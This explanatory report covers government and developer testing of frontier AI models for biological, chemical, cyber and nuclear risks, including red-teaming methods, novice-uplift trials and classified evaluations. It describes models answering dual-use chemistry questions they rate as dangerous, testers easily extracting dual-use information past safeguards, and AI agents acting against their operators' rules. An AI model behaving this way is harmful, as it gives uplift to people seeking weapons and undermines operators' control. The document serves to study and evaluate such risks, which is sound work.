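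News outlets disagreed about which older agreements had been renegotiated. NIST wrote that the new agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware took this to mean the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nextgov took it to mean earlier voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI themselves. The first reading is more likely, because NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* had announced the 2024 agreements as the first of their kind.

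By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements, a fast pace for a small office. But the figure is hard to interpret because NIST didn't say how many different models it covered, how many tests came before release, or how long each took. A quick check of one hacking skill and a month of work on biological weapons could each count as one evaluation.

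Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters report, said the link had stopped working and later redirected to CAISI's site. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that CAISI had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its order on AI. Neither outlet reported that any agreement had ended.

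A voluntary testing agreement can continue through a serious dispute between a developer and the government, as Anthropic's did. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still open in May. Tom's Hardware nevertheless listed Anthropic among the companies that had renegotiated their testing agreements. The company may have found it easier to keep cooperating with CAISI because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and does not buy weapons.

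### The orders behind the testing

Four White House documents, apart from Executive Order 14409, have shaped this work since 2023. Two of them no longer apply.

| Document | What it did for testing | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Told NIST to write testing guidelines; made some developers report red-team results | Revoked, January 2025 |
| National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | Divided testing among the institute and other agencies | Rescinded, June 2026 |
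| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Gave CAISI the lead in national-security assessments | Current policy, without the force of law |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | Told defence and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with developers | In force |

The government came closest to compelling access with President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own red-teaming but not to hand over the models. Section 4.1(a) also led NIST to publish draft guidelines on misuse in July 2024. Biden's 2024 memorandum required the institute to build on that draft with advice on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities and on testing whether safeguards work, according to the law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

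The 2024 memorandum also divided the testing among agencies. The AI Safety Institute became the main contact for companies and took on voluntary, unclassified tests, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It had to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, while the NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop a rapid classified testing capability, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reports that the NSA took cyber threats, the Energy Department took nuclear and radiological risks, and Homeland Security, working with other agencies, took chemical and biological threats.

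This division left each kind of secret with officials who already held it. It also risked scattering the results, so Biden required every agency that conducted or funded AI safety tests to share the findings with the institute within 30 days, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*. The text held by the American Presidency Project also refers to a classified annex with further instructions, on matters that include countering adversaries' use of AI.

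The Trump administration renamed the institute before it changed the memorandum. In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced plans to turn the institute into CAISI. Lutnick kept it as industry's main point of contact for testing and left it inside NIST, as a presentation by NIST (2025) shows. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. A month later, the AI Action Plan gave CAISI the lead in assessing models for national-security risks. Under the plan, regulators were also to explore using such evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems.

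In June 2026, President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier document "and associated guidance" in Section 3(f). The reasons given in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) concern the government's own use of AI, chiefly slow adoption and dependence on single suppliers. But the rescission also ended the division of testing and the 30-day rule on sharing results, and the public text replaces neither.

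The new memorandum does not mention CAISI, and the commerce secretary is not among the 15 officials to whom Trump addressed it. Under Section 4(c), the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director must instead develop partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These may include joint red-team exercises, shared intelligence about threats, help with vetting staff and better protection of data centres. The stated purpose is to secure American AI technology, including against "malicious distillation", in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers. A red-team exercise with that purpose might test whether an intruder could copy a model but not whether the model could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

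CAISI's work did not depend only on Biden's memorandum, because Lutnick had separately made it the companies' contact and the Action Plan had given it a task. The Energy Department also keeps whatever authority Congress has given it over nuclear matters. Homeland Security's responsibility for chemical and biological testing is less certain, because the new memorandum doesn't publicly assign that work to anyone. A classified annex, which was due within 90 days, may assign it.

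Neither Lutnick's directive nor the Action Plan is a law, and a future secretary or president could withdraw either. As of May 2026, Congress had considered draft bills to give CAISI permanent legal standing but had passed none. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler went further in November 2026 with the American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. It would make developers give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The bill would make access mandatory rather than voluntary, while Executive Order 14409 of June 2026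 expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

An agreement with CAISI would be worth much less if the centre had to rely on its own staff, because few of them could judge a warhead design or a method of making a toxin. The TRAINS Taskforce lets it borrow people who can. NIST announced the group on 20 November 2024, with the institute in the chair and these founding members:

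- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which handles the department's adoption of AI;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber-defence agency CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, part of the health department.

Their planned work covered more than weapons of mass destruction. NIST listed radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other areas. Members were to lend expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

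Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is one of the ten laboratories. It sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI. Baweja said the group could evaluate models before deployment and work out whether people could use them for harmful activities (PNNL, 2024). A psychologist's expertise is relevant because uplift depends on what a person does with an answer as well as on whether the answer is correct.

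The taskforce had more than ten member agencies by May 2026. How much it had grown is hard to say, because the founding total depends on whether the NSA, for instance, is counted separately from the Defense Department. The headline of the 2024 announcement listed six participants, including the Commerce Department. NIST has not said what each member contributes to a typical test, so the number of agencies actively involved may be small.

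NIST presented TRAINS as a way to carry out Biden's memorandum, which no longer applies, and Trump's memorandum doesn't mention TRAINS. The agencies have still continued to work together in some form. In October 2026, CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's security centre, renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the practices drew partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office as well.

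### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on developers' consent, because no British statute lets it demand a model. In May 2026, Microsoft announced a testing agreement with it alongside the American one, and Fox Business called the two similar. When the British government renamed the institute in February 2025, ministers said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces, and run a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

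The British arrangement is simpler for a company in one respect, because a single institute tests across several domains and brings in the security agencies itself. American developers now deal with both CAISSI and the partnerships of the June 2026 memorandum. But the legal position is much the same in both countries, and either government could lose access if a developer changed its mind.

Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a provider that refuses. These evaluations cover systemic risks from models on the European market and differ from classified tests run by defence or intelligence agencies.

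### Bringing a model and a classified test together

Classified testing has to protect both the government's test questions and the developer's model weights. The government will only put its questions on computers it has approved, but the developer doesn't want the weights to leave its control.

Testers can't send classified questions over the developer's ordinary connection, so they need the model on a secure system. An agency can copy the weights into its own facility, or the developer can run the model in a data centre that the government has approved for classified work. Biden's 2024 memorandum required the Energy Department to maintain both classified and unclassified testing of AI models for nuclear risks and to ensure the secure transfer of models, according to the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*.

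Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving an agency a copy of the weights. Each copy is another target for thieves, who would most want one with reduced safeguards. The developer must also trust the agency to use the copy only for testing, which is difficult for a company already arguing with the Pentagon about military use.

Even if a developer is willing to give access, testing requires enough hardware to run the model. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), each stored in two bytes, would need ten specialised chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its two terabytes of weights. Thorough elicitation also requires many attempts at each task. If a test has 500 tasks, each tried 100 times for half an hour per attempt, and the facility can run 20 attempts at once, the test takes 1,250 hours, or about 52 days. The Gottheimer bill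 would give the NSA 30 days, unless it obtained the extension. A facility with too few chips would have to cut the number of attempts and might then underestimate the model's capabilities.

The June 2026 memorandum suggests that the government expected to need more capacity. Section 4(b) orders a plan for high-security facilities for advanced AI computing and a test range for national-security uses. Congress would have to fund the range.

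It is just as hard to find staff who know both the model and the weapon. The developer's own engineers usually know best how to get good work out of a model, but those without clearances can't see where it went wrong on a classified question. Government specialists may know the weapon but have little experience with the model. Clearing some of the company's engineers would help, which is presumably one reason the memorandum offers assistance with vetting.

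Hiring outside testers doesn't remove this difficulty. Gottheimer argues that they lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends one kind of outside tester, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and defence contracts and don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add another step to a review that is already short of time, but their staff could start without waiting years for a building or a clearance.

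Testers can also reduce the amount of classified work by running a large set of unclassified tasks on the company's servers and taking only the questions that depend on secrets into the secure facility. This works best when the unclassified tasks require the same skills as the classified ones. It works badly when the test is whether the model knows a secret, such as a particular fact about a weapon.

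Another approach lets each side keep its secret while the test runs. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). In one general technique of this kind, the developer sends encrypted weights and the tester sends encrypted questions to a sealed part of a processor, which the machine's owner can't look into. The processor decrypts them there, runs the test and releases only the results that both sides agreed on beforehand. Security officials would still have to approve the processor for classified questions. If the processor releases only a score, testers can't read the failed answers to find out whether the model lacked the knowledge or they asked the questions badly.

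## Tests for biological and chemical weapons

Journals and textbooks contain much of the science behind biological and chemical weapons, so a company can run many tests in these fields on its own computers, using testers without security clearances. But making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. Testers can find out what information a model provides by questioning it, but it is harder to judge whether someone could use that information in a laboratory.

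### The experts and the skill they can't write down

No single profession can make that judgement. A virologist can tell whether advice on growing a virus would work and whether it would help a beginner avoid a typical mistake. A synthetic chemist can do the same for a method of making a toxic compound. Former staff of state weapons programmes know about problems that journals seldom cover, such as keeping an agent stable in storage. Intelligence analysts know what past groups attempted and why they failed, so they can say whether a technically sound plan suits the adversary in the threat model.

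Developers hire some of these people through contractors. According to Signature Science's *National Security*, the firm's chemists and biologists work with specialists in weapons threats to check a model's safeguards and the accuracy of its expert-level answers.

These experts find it hardest to test tacit knowledge, the skills and intuitions that people have but struggle to put into words. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a nonprofit that builds biosecurity tests for AI models, rank such skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn to measure small volumes and keep samples sterile in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to run a whole procedure correctly or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to different equipment or diagnose a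 failure that nobody has documented can take years.

A written test can include questions about documented failures, but evaluators have to watch people work to find out whether those people would notice that the cells in front of them look unhealthy, and whether a model's explanation would help.

Specialists disagree about how much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps with research and planning, but most of the difficult steps remain physical. She points out that an attacker who must complete seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. Jia and colleagues answer such arguments by saying that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology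 and biomedical science in 2022.

Neither argument is conclusive. Most of those graduates had teachers and equipment, which the novice in a threat model lacks. Olvera's calculation covers only one attempt at each step. An attacker who could make five independent attempts at each step would have about a 97% chance of completing any one step and about an 80% chance of completing all seven. But repeated attempts help only people who can tell when a step has failed, which is partly a tacit skill.

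### Conversations with experts

Testers have developed methods ranging from conversations to question sets, planning exercises and laboratory trials. Each is slower and more expensive than the one before it, and closer to what an attacker would have to do.

Anthropic published an early example of the first rung in July 2023, in *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning the company's models about harmful biology. The models sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though in most areas they did so infrequently. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Anthropic warned that models without safeguards could speed up biological misuse within two or three years. It found that changing how models were trained and filtering their answers reduced the harmful output. The exercise had no comparison group,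 so it could not measure uplift.

Anthropic reported that experts disagreed in its later tests, in early 2025. Some saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work, while others found too many critical failures for an attack to succeed. Both groups could have been right, since a model can improve at several stages and still fail at an essential one.

An expert talking with a model can find risks that a prepared questionnaire would miss. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which summarises New York Times reporting, describes tests by David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist. Without being asked, one chatbot gave him further steps in a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The developer later added safeguards, but Relman thought them insufficient.

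Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said in response to the reporting that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real harm. Conversations like Relman's can't resolve that dispute because they have no comparison group. Relman's expertise also makes the model look more useful than it would be to a beginner, because he knows what to ask, notices wrong answers and can supply a missing step without realising it.

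### Question sets

Question sets are cheaper to repeat, because software can put the same questions to every new model. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about identifying and fixing problems in experiments, so it probably comes as close to measuring tacit knowledge as a written test can. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. A researcher at METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on such questions in early 2025, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty.

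People using a model don't necessarily score as well as the model does alone. On the same test, novices working with models scored only 28% in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a wider study by Scale AI's research division. Novices in the study were given biology problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"), with up to 13 hours for the longest. ("Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.) Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four question sets that the experts had taken. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

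The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post on the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices were still wrong about five times in six. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences.) The study's result on safeguards is less open to dispute. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models.

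Newer tests have the model carry out tasks rather than answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) consists of tasks that need both biology and software skills, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one check outside the benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a liquid-handling robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. This bears on the debate about tacit skill, because someone using such a robot doesn't need to be practised at measuring liquids by hand. They still have to obtain the robot, load it and recognise a failed run. The benchmark's scores exclude any task that a model refused, so they measure only how well it does the tasks it accepts.

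Government testers have reported similar progress. In December 2025, UK AISI found that major models could reliably write procedures for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments, according to the Hindustan Times. A model that can't write a sound procedure is unlikely to help a novice much. But testers can't tell from a high score whether a novice would follow the procedure correctly, or even ask for the right one.

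### Planning exercises

In planning exercises, participants play an adversary and write an attack plan with or without a model, and specialists score the plan. These exercises can cover more of an attack than a question set, including obtaining materials, avoiding detection and choosing between methods.

RAND ran the best-known early test, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). A dozen small teams of researchers played non-state attackers in realistic scenarios. Some had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how likely each team's plan was to work, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a model.

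The result was consistent with other studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that controlled studies of general-purpose models in this period found limited evidence of a substantial gain over internet access. But with a dozen teams, Mouton, Lucas and Guest could have detected only a very large effect. They also did not measure how far the models were from being useful, so their result, now mainly of historical interest, could not be used to predict whether the next generation would help.

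Developers still use the method. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a spring 2026 model, with expert red-teaming, automated question sets and two planning trials, one on virology procedures and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. Planning trials need no laboratory and take days or weeks instead of months.

The weakness of tests that score written plans is that specialists have to judge a plan without seeing anyone carry it out. Models also write fluently, so specialists may score a model's plan higher than a clumsily written one that would work. If plans from both groups contain mistakes that would make them fail, as even the best plan did in Anthropic's study of early 2025, the difference in their scores is a poor measure of the difference in danger.

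### A trial in a laboratory

The highest level of testing puts people in a laboratory. Few researchers had attempted this before 2025, and the published studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a particular small protein. The researchers warn that even small studies like this can take months to plan and run.

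*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

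The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together these imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The organisers gave each participant goals and safety training but no procedures, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

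The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was completing the three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus), and almost nobody completed all three.

| Completed the core sequence | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

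The difference was one person, which was far from statistically significant (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this outcome alone, the models might have cut a novice's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them.

Smaller outcomes mostly favoured the model group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

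Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the analysis's assumptions, there was about an 85% probability that the AI models helped at all. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect on the core sequence. That seems fair if "large" means a fivefold increase. A doubling remains possible, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main outcome.

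Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded images. But heavier users did no better at the cell task than lighter ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the model group became less convinced that models helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped.

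Participants had some advantages over an attacker. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But they could not study in the evenings, ask another person for help or continue after eight weeks, and a determined attacker might do all three.

#### Why the models helped so little

Some readers took the result as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, while others attributed it to the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, used the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks to check. It concentrated on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any laboratory work. This is a computational problem, so a good model should help.

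The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them finished the task, so hands-on skill appeared to be the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect pieces, and then used the incorrect ones. In the reanalysis, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

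Wrong advice had therefore ruined many participants' chances before their manual skill could make a difference. Skill was still important, since 17 of the 29 who chose correctly failed. The 41% success rate may also overstate how well the others would have done with the right choice, because people careful enough to choose correctly were perhaps better in the laboratory too.

#### What the trial can't say about 2026 models

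Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes and coped better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This is reasonable, but correct advice in a test of transcripts doesn't show that a novice asking their own questions could finish an experiment.

The trial's upper limit of 2.62 applies only to mid-2025 models, the people who took part and the eight weeks they had, so a 2026 model could exceed it. Hong and colleagues say their result may be unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case, especially where someone connects a model to laboratory automation or specialised biology tools. Testers also cannot calculate a newer model's effect from its question-set scores, because nobody has a formula for converting those scores into laboratory performance. Models from 2025 already outscored most virologists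 on written questions, yet novices using them gained little in the laboratory.

Knowing the uplift figure would be valuable. In a survey connected with the trial, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat study found a fivefold uplift, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The same groups had greatly overestimated how many novices would finish, so their outbreak forecasts also deserve caution. Repeating the trial for each new model is hardly practical, though. Active Site finished its sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

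### Chemical weapons and DualChem

Public testing for chemical weapons is less extensive than for biological weapons. Anthropic's June 2026 report on a new model has about one page of chemical results and about eleven pages of biological results. One reason is that an infectious agent can spread by itself, whereas the harm from a chemical usually depends on how much someone makes and releases. A participant in the online discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* accepts this difference but argues that chemistry still needs separate attention, because many compounds outside the usual lists of chemical weapons could cause large-scale harm.

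In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement the two announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis methods, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them.

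DualChem's questions are ambiguous, unlike the plainly harmful requests in Scale's earlier FORTRESS benchmark. The same question might come from a student, a drug company or a poisoner. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about making a protein, where the process is the same whether the product is good or bad.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts' ratings. Models still answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Sehwag's team had expected models to refuse more often when they rated the risk high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

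This last finding matters most for safeguards. In Scale's tests, recognition and refusal were largely separate, so a developer can't assume that a model which recognises danger will act on it. Answering a dual-use question is not necessarily a failure, but it is more worrying when both the experts and the model rated the question as high in risk and low in benefit. The published figures don't include how often models answered those questions correctly.

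Sehwag said that Scale also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. The accuracy figures don't measure that, because the reported tests included no novices, with or without a model. Scale keeps the questions private, as it does part of FORTRESS, so outsiders can't check the company's description of the questions or its results.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

A developer must then decide from this evidence how dangerous a model is. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 (CB stands for chemical and biological).

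A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, gives a longer version: the model must be able to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes that threshold as functionally replacing the rare expert talent that limits their development. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a new model.)

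The thresholds therefore differ in both the adversary and the weapon. Question sets and novice trials are mainly relevant to CB-1. For CB-2, Anthropic also uses automated research problems. For Mythos 5, these included designing RNA sequences and predicting how changes to the outer shell of a gene-carrying virus would affect its assembly. These tasks resemble parts of an expert's work but don't involve a weapon.

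In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. In its *System Card* (2026), the company called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, Anthropic found it difficult to say whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop biological or chemical weapons. Treating it as a CB-1 model was partly a precaution. For Mythos 5.1, the company said outright that the model had CB-1 capabilities and again placed it below CB-2.

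A model can significantly help a well-resourced group and still fall below the higher threshold, because CB-2 depends on whether the model can take a particular person's place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of developing a novel weapon without a certain rare specialist and a 40% chance with that specialist. A model that raises the team's chance from 2% to 6% triples it, but it has not replaced the specialist, because it adds four percentage points where the specialist would add 38.

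A team that already employs the specialist could also gain. The model might search the literature, check calculations and draft procedures, leaving the specialist free for the decisions that nobody else can make. The team would finish sooner, though the model would still depend on the specialist's judgement. A model could also give a great deal of help to a group working on a known weapon without coming near CB-2, because that threshold concerns only novel weapons.

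This reading works if CB-2 requires a model to replace experts. But *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, says that Anthropic asks whether a model can substitute for expert researchers "or meaningfully accelerate" them. If acceleration is enough, the reading is weaker, because significant uplift to a group with experts comes close to meeting the definition. Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons between the two models, according to its August 2026 *Risk Report*, so the June and later judgements may not rest on the same standard.

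The danger that some critics consider most important also falls in the gap between the thresholds. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts comes before uplift to novices and matters more, so studies should concentrate on realistic attackers. Mythos 5 illustrates this argument, since its most serious acknowledged effect was on well-resourced groups. CB-1 is too low a bar to be informative about such groups, and a model can fall short of CB-2 while still being very useful to them.

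## Tests for nuclear weapons knowledge

A developer can hire virologists and chemists to question its model, but it can't hire nuclear weapons designers on the same terms, because American law makes most of their specialist knowledge secret and bars them from sharing it with people who lack a clearance. Testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge therefore depends on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff already know the classified information. The best-documented case is the agency's work with Anthropic.

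### Why a company can't run the test alone

Nuclear weapons secrets belong to a legal category called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's entry *Restricted Data*, based on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret without any such decision, so lawyers call it "born secret". It stays secret until the government finds, under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, that publishing it would pose no undue risk to the country's defence and security.

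This definition could cover much of a university course on reactors. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) narrows it with a list of presumptions that officials use as starting points, including the following.

| Subject | Presumed secret | Presumed open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Detailed designs and functional descriptions | General effects of nuclear explosions |
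| Making the material | Details of critical steps or components | General descriptions and theory |
| Properties of materials | Behaviour inside a nuclear explosion, if useful mainly for weapons | Uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure |
| Reactors | Special features of military reactors | Civilian power reactors, but not enrichment technology |

A model's answers about unclassified nuclear topics reveal little about how dangerous it is, since a good library has the same information. Questions about classified details reveal more, but staff without clearances don't know which details matter. They also can't grade the answers, because a confident but wrong description of a weapon component may look just like a correct one.

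Hiring a retired weapons scientist as a consultant doesn't solve the problem, because the same regulations bar people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of published claims that may fall into that category. Marking the correct answers in a chatbot's transcript would be much the same as confirming such claims.

Even a test built entirely from public sources could create secret material, because the regulations let officials classify a combination of facts that are each harmless alone. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, a legal analysis from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson illustrate this with a 1979 case. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and other public sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing it, arguing that the danger lay in concepts nobody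 had previously disclosed together, and a judge granted a preliminary injunction.

Zhang and Henderson think that a court could well treat a chatbot's bomb-making instructions the same way. The judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the regulations make "born secret" less automatic for private companies than it sounds. Only the energy secretary or deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do it in writing. The criminal penalties that Zhang and Henderson describe also apply only to someone who intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that the data will be used to do so. A company that tests its own model is therefore not obviously breaking the law. But it can't easily find out what would be illegal, because the people who know may not tell it.

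### A year of testing in secret

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported in November that the NNSA had begun red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April. The NNSA then red-teamed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

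This arrangement let NNSA staff ask about real weapon details, compare the answers with what they knew, and follow up on worrying ones without revealing anything to the company. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

President Biden's 2024 memorandum, since rescinded, made it official policy to test AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge and put the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in the lead, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. The memorandum gave the department 120 days to develop rapid tests, including some that used Restricted Data.

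Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found in the pilot, so the public doesn't know whether either Claude model revealed a secret, came close to revealing one or made elementary mistakes. The partnership's published figures are for a classifier that the two organisations built afterwards.

### From secrets to a classifier

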